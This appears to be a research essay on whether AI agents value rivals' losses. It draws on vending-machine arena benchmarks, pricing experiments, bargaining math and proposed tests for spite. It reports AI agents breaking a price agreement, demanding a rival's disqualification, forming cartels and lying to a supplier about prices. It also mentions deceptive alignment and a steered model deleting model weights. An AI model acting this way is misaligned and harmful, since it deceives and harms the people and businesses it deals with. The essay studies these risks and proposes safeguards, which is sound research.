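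We would most like to see the same market run twice, once with the instruction "maximise your profit" and once with "do better than your rival". In the earlier pricing example, two agents that followed the first instruction perfectly would charge 4 and earn 32 each, while two that followed the second perfectly would charge 3 and earn 27 each. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for language models. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses both kinds of wording, but in different scenarios. One chief executive maximises "total profit" in a fight for market share, and another maximises "competitive position" in talks about environmental policy. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) compares plain, cooperative and deceptive instructions, but all three tell the model to maximise its own score.

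Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending machine business, comes a little closer. A model runs the business alone for one simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. BusinessDay reports that the instructions for an earlier run were to "do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance after one year". In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes their mission as making more money than the other models. The table shows average final balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), with six solo runs per model and four arena games between the three.

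| Model | Alone | In the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three models earned less in the arena, by 12% to 27%. Some of that loss must come from sharing customers, and we can't separate that part from the effect of the instruction to win. Separating them would require a second set of arena games in which each model was told only to maximise its own balance.

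The models' behaviour in the arena is more informative than their balances. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a July game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol demanded that the simulated management penalise or disqualify Opus.

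A self-interested seller would also have undercut, although this looks vicious. Sol took a rival's customers by giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin. Disqualifying Opus would also have been profitable, because it would have removed a competitor.

Models in the arena also formed cartels, which help rivals. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. A relative-payoff agent gains nothing from a cartel that raises everyone's profit equally, unless it plans to cheat. So telling a model to make more money than the others doesn't reliably turn it into an agent with s = 1.

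### Instructions to earn

Language models tend to be too gentle with rivals when the instructions mention only profit. In a market where firms choose quantities, a harm weight would push output above the equilibrium level and the price below it. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found that when two language models competed, the price instead gradually rose above the equilibrium level and then levelled off. Against a firm that always produced the equilibrium quantity, a language model gradually settled on that quantity too.

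Results are similar in price competition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices in markets with only language-model sellers ended between the one-period equilibrium and nearly the monopoly price, depending on how the researchers set up the agents. Two spiteful sellers would have ended with prices below the equilibrium. Against simple programs that undercut their rivals, the models raised their own prices to get the programs to raise theirs.

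Some of this gentleness may come from the prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), pairs of bidding agents moved over ten rounds towards the outcome with the highest joint payoff, but their instructions were to establish "a low-bid cooperation state". Tran and Yu's trading prompt, by contrast, stated the goal of maximising total profit and never mentioned competition, collusion or punishment. In their pricing tests, only one of nine prompted models punished a rival that cut its price, and most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

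Simple bargaining games also give little sign of spite. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four language models with human players. When they could divide a sum as they liked, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did. In ultimatum bargaining, every model except DeepSeek would accept smaller shares than people would. In Levine's model, a player who accepts a smaller share has a lower harm weight, so those three language models look less spiteful than the average person.

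Low cooperation isn't evidence of spite either, because a self-interested player defects in a one-round prisoner's dilemma just as a spiteful one does. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games over 51,906 trials and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The end of a repeated game is more informative, because cooperating there can't earn anything later. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round. The newest Google models cooperated until punishment became impossible and then always defected, as we would expect from self-interested players.

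Profit-seeking models harm others even when they have no rivals. In a solo vending run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda and then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price. The lie got Opus cheaper soda, and whether the supplier lost money made no difference to Opus's profit.

### Four ways training could produce spite

None of this rules out that training could make some future model spiteful. In 2023, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argued that it might, in work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could cause conflict and suffering. Their definition of spite includes a general wish to harm, the vengefulness discussed earlier, and hostility towards a particular group. They describe four ways training could select for these motives.

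Training could produce spite by accident because spite works as a commitment. If others back down before an agent that is willing to take losses in a fight, training will reward that willingness. The theory is solid for games like chicken and the quantity game, provided that rivals can observe the agent's preferences or learn to respond to its behaviour. There is much less evidence that language models would discover this use of spite. Tran and Yu trained a small model by reinforcement learning against a seller that kept undercutting it. A price war would have deterred the seller and paid for itself, but the model never learned to wage one because it rarely tried. It learned to match the price cuts instead. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into training, the model learned them, but in three of four runs it used them mostly in the situations where it had been forced to. A larger model that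 explored more might learn by itself to punish rivals at a loss.

Spite could also earn reward directly if training rewards agents for beating each other. When Macé and colleagues published their post, a reader pointed out that language-model training had no phase of competition between agents "so far". Some training methods now include such competition. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains models through zero-sum language games against themselves, and *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains social agents with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *GameSmith* (2026) scales up the approach with synthesised games.

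Whether these games favour spite is less clear. As the first section showed, a model that maximises its own payoff in a constant-sum game makes the same moves as one that minimises its opponent's. Training therefore neither favours nor removes the spiteful objective, and which objective develops depends on which is easier for the network to learn. The pressure towards spite is stronger in mixed-motive games where the agent with the higher score survives.

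*SPIRAL* reports that the reasoning skills models learn in these games carry over to other tasks. We don't yet know whether a preference for opponents' losses would too. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* describes research in which training models to win sales, votes or attention made them less aligned with social values, but that is different from valuing a competitor's loss.

A model could also pick up spite from people. Humans take revenge on partners they will never meet again, and they often see negotiations as more zero-sum than they are. A model trained to imitate them, or to satisfy their judgements, might learn the same habits. There is good evidence that training data shapes a model's character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and that later training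 weakened this effect without removing it. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) produced behaviour resembling human antisocial traits by fine-tuning models on narrow data.

Finally, a model might generalise badly from training that contained little or no reward for spite. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If no agent betrays another during training, none carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. A simple tendency to hurt defectors may also be easier for a network to learn than a calculation of how much punishment is needed to deter them. Models do sometimes generalise in surprising ways like this. After researchers trained one model on sloppy computer code, it answered harmless questions with suggestions such as enslaving humans or killing a husband (Quanta Magazine,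 2025). However, that model had no rival, and its answers don't show that it would accept a loss to hurt anyone.

### What spite would do to a negotiation

The argument also needs spite to make costly conflict more likely. Suppose two AI systems can divide 10 units peacefully or fight, and each expects to come out of a fight with 3. A self-interested system accepts any share of at least 3, so every division from 3–7 to 7–3 suits both. With harm weight s, each system will accept a share only if it is at least

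(3 + 7s) / (1 + s)

At s = 0.5, the acceptable divisions run only from 4.33 to 5.67. At s = 1, an equal split is the only possible agreement, and both systems are indifferent between that and fighting. Neither system knows exactly what the other will accept, so a narrower range makes it easier to demand too much and end up in a fight. Macé and colleagues explain the effect in the same way, saying that a spiteful agent minds destruction less because the other side suffers too, and values victory more because the other side gets less. They add that spite could stop well-intentioned AI systems from forming alliances against dangerous ones. A spiteful system might also cause suffering for its own sake, even without a dispute.

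The conflict itself matters much to humans only if at least one of the systems is pursuing roughly what humans want. Otherwise, both would ignore human preferences whether or not they fought.

### Prevention and its doubtful payoff

Many of the proposed remedies would take little effort. Developers could choose between models by their absolute scores rather than by which one wins, or add some reward for benefiting others. They could search for situations that provoke a model into conflict and penalise spiteful responses. They could also replace zero-sum games, and games like chicken, with tasks that teach the same skills. Macé and colleagues exempt safety methods that need opponents, such as debate, in which models argue against each other to help a human judge. When models learn from people, developers could filter out spiteful examples and tell the people demonstrating a task not to retaliate.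 The results in *Alignment Pretraining* make filtering look more promising than it did in 2023, although nobody has shown that it reduces spite in particular.

A harder problem is that a useful agent must sometimes punish, because others can exploit an agent that never retaliates. Developers therefore need to tell deterrence from vengeance before they can penalise vengeance.

Removing spite might also backfire, because a system that others see as less spiteful may get worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals often won't know about the change or will already have committed to a bargaining position. They judge that reducing spite is only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

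They are more doubtful that developers can make a system less spiteful at all in the cases where it would matter most, when the system has ended up with goals its developers didn't intend. Preferences are a reasonable target because an agent has reason to protect whatever preferences it has, which makes them more lasting than its other habits. But if a model's goals depend heavily on the order of events in training, developers would need to predict which rough motives form early and what they eventually become. If the order matters little, a less competitive reward could help, unless networks naturally tend towards deceptive alignment, where a model with other goals behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later.

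Macé and colleagues aren't confident that spite could arise by either path. They concluded that the topic deserved some of their group's effort "for now", partly because developers might be easily persuaded to adopt the remedies. They also said they would change its priority if AI training turned out to be especially likely or unlikely to favour spite. The spread of self-play since then is a reason to raise the priority. Profit-seeking models have behaved gently, but this is only a weak reason to lower it because most of those models probably had little competitive training.

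### Would the model pay to hurt a rival?

A sceptic can explain all the harm in the vending games without spite, because undercutting brings customers and lying brings cheaper stock. An instruction to win also doesn't give an agent a lasting preference, since the operator can delete it from the prompt. Companies have little reason to want spiteful agents either, because, as Aradhye and colleagues argue, shareholders usually won't accept a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor. I find these arguments convincing for the models tested so far, but less so for a future model whose developers never check for spite.

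A test for spite would let a model lower a rival's payoff at its own expense, when nothing it does can bring a later gain. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) came close to this with eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model chose one of four ways to give points to itself and another model. It could then revise its choice after learning who was ahead, and again after seeing what the other had supposedly chosen. There were 896 conversations for each set of options. Two of the sets are shown below, and the last option in the first set was worked out from the published scores.

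| Option | First set: own / other's points | Second set: own / other's points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 / 7 | 5 / 7 |
| B | 4 / 2 | 4 / 1 |
| C | 1 / −1 | 2 / −2 |
| D | −3 / −5 | −1 / −6 |

A self-interested model chooses A in both sets. In the first set, B is best when s is between 0.2 and 1, and D is best above 1. In the second set, B is best when s is between 0.17 and 0.67, C is best between 0.67 and 0.75, and D is best above 0.75.

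Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time in both sets, and Mistral Small also kept choosing it. A model that chooses B gives up 1 point to take 5 or 6 from the other model, which fits either a harm weight between 0.2 and 0.67 or a dislike of being behind. Ramamoorthy and colleagues nonetheless call the behaviour of Claude and DeepSeek ethical but rigid, and they call Mistral Small cooperative. In the second set, Llama 4 Maverick chose options that gave up more of its own points and penalised its opponent heavily, which would need a weight above 0.67. The researchers describe Llama as highly self-interested, but their formula for self-interest is reversed, since a model scores zero by taking the most points for itself. Grok-3-mini mostly pursued its own points.

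These choices still don't prove spite, because the models may have interpreted the prompt as an instruction to win. The prompt presented the task as a 100-point evaluation and repeatedly included whether they were ahead. Claude explained that a modest advantage was "reasonable in a competitive evaluation".

In an experiment without competition, *The Pain Axis* (2026) gave the model Qwen 2.5 32B a choice between deleting another model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and doing nothing. Deletion carried no penalty, so an agent with even a tiny harm weight should have chosen it. Qwen never did under normal conditions. When the researchers altered its internal activity along a direction associated with pain, it deleted the other model's weights in 58% of first choices. But it also deleted its own weights 75% of the time when the alternative was doing nothing, so it seems to have become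 generally destructive rather than hostile to others in particular.

A better test would borrow from experiments with people. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), human participants could spend up to 40 pence of their own money to reduce someone else's bonus, knowing that nobody would profit. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gives models a similar choice after a partner has failed to return a favour. They can give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner, and the game then ends, so the punishment can't deter anyone. A model that does this puts a weight of at least 0.2 on the partner's loss, but only when the partner has behaved badly. Offering the same choice with a partner who has done nothing wrong would separate vengefulness from general spite, and varying the number of points given up would show how strong each one is.

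However, giving up 6 points is a sacrifice for a language model only if it is trying to earn points. The instructions should therefore tell it to maximise its own points and leave out rankings and opponents' scores. A model that still gave up points to hurt an innocent partner would be going against its instructions. To rule out simple mistakes, researchers could also include an option that loses the model the same number of points but affects nobody else. Running the test on the same model before and after zero-sum self-play would show whether learning to win had also taught it to pursue the other side's losses for their own sake.
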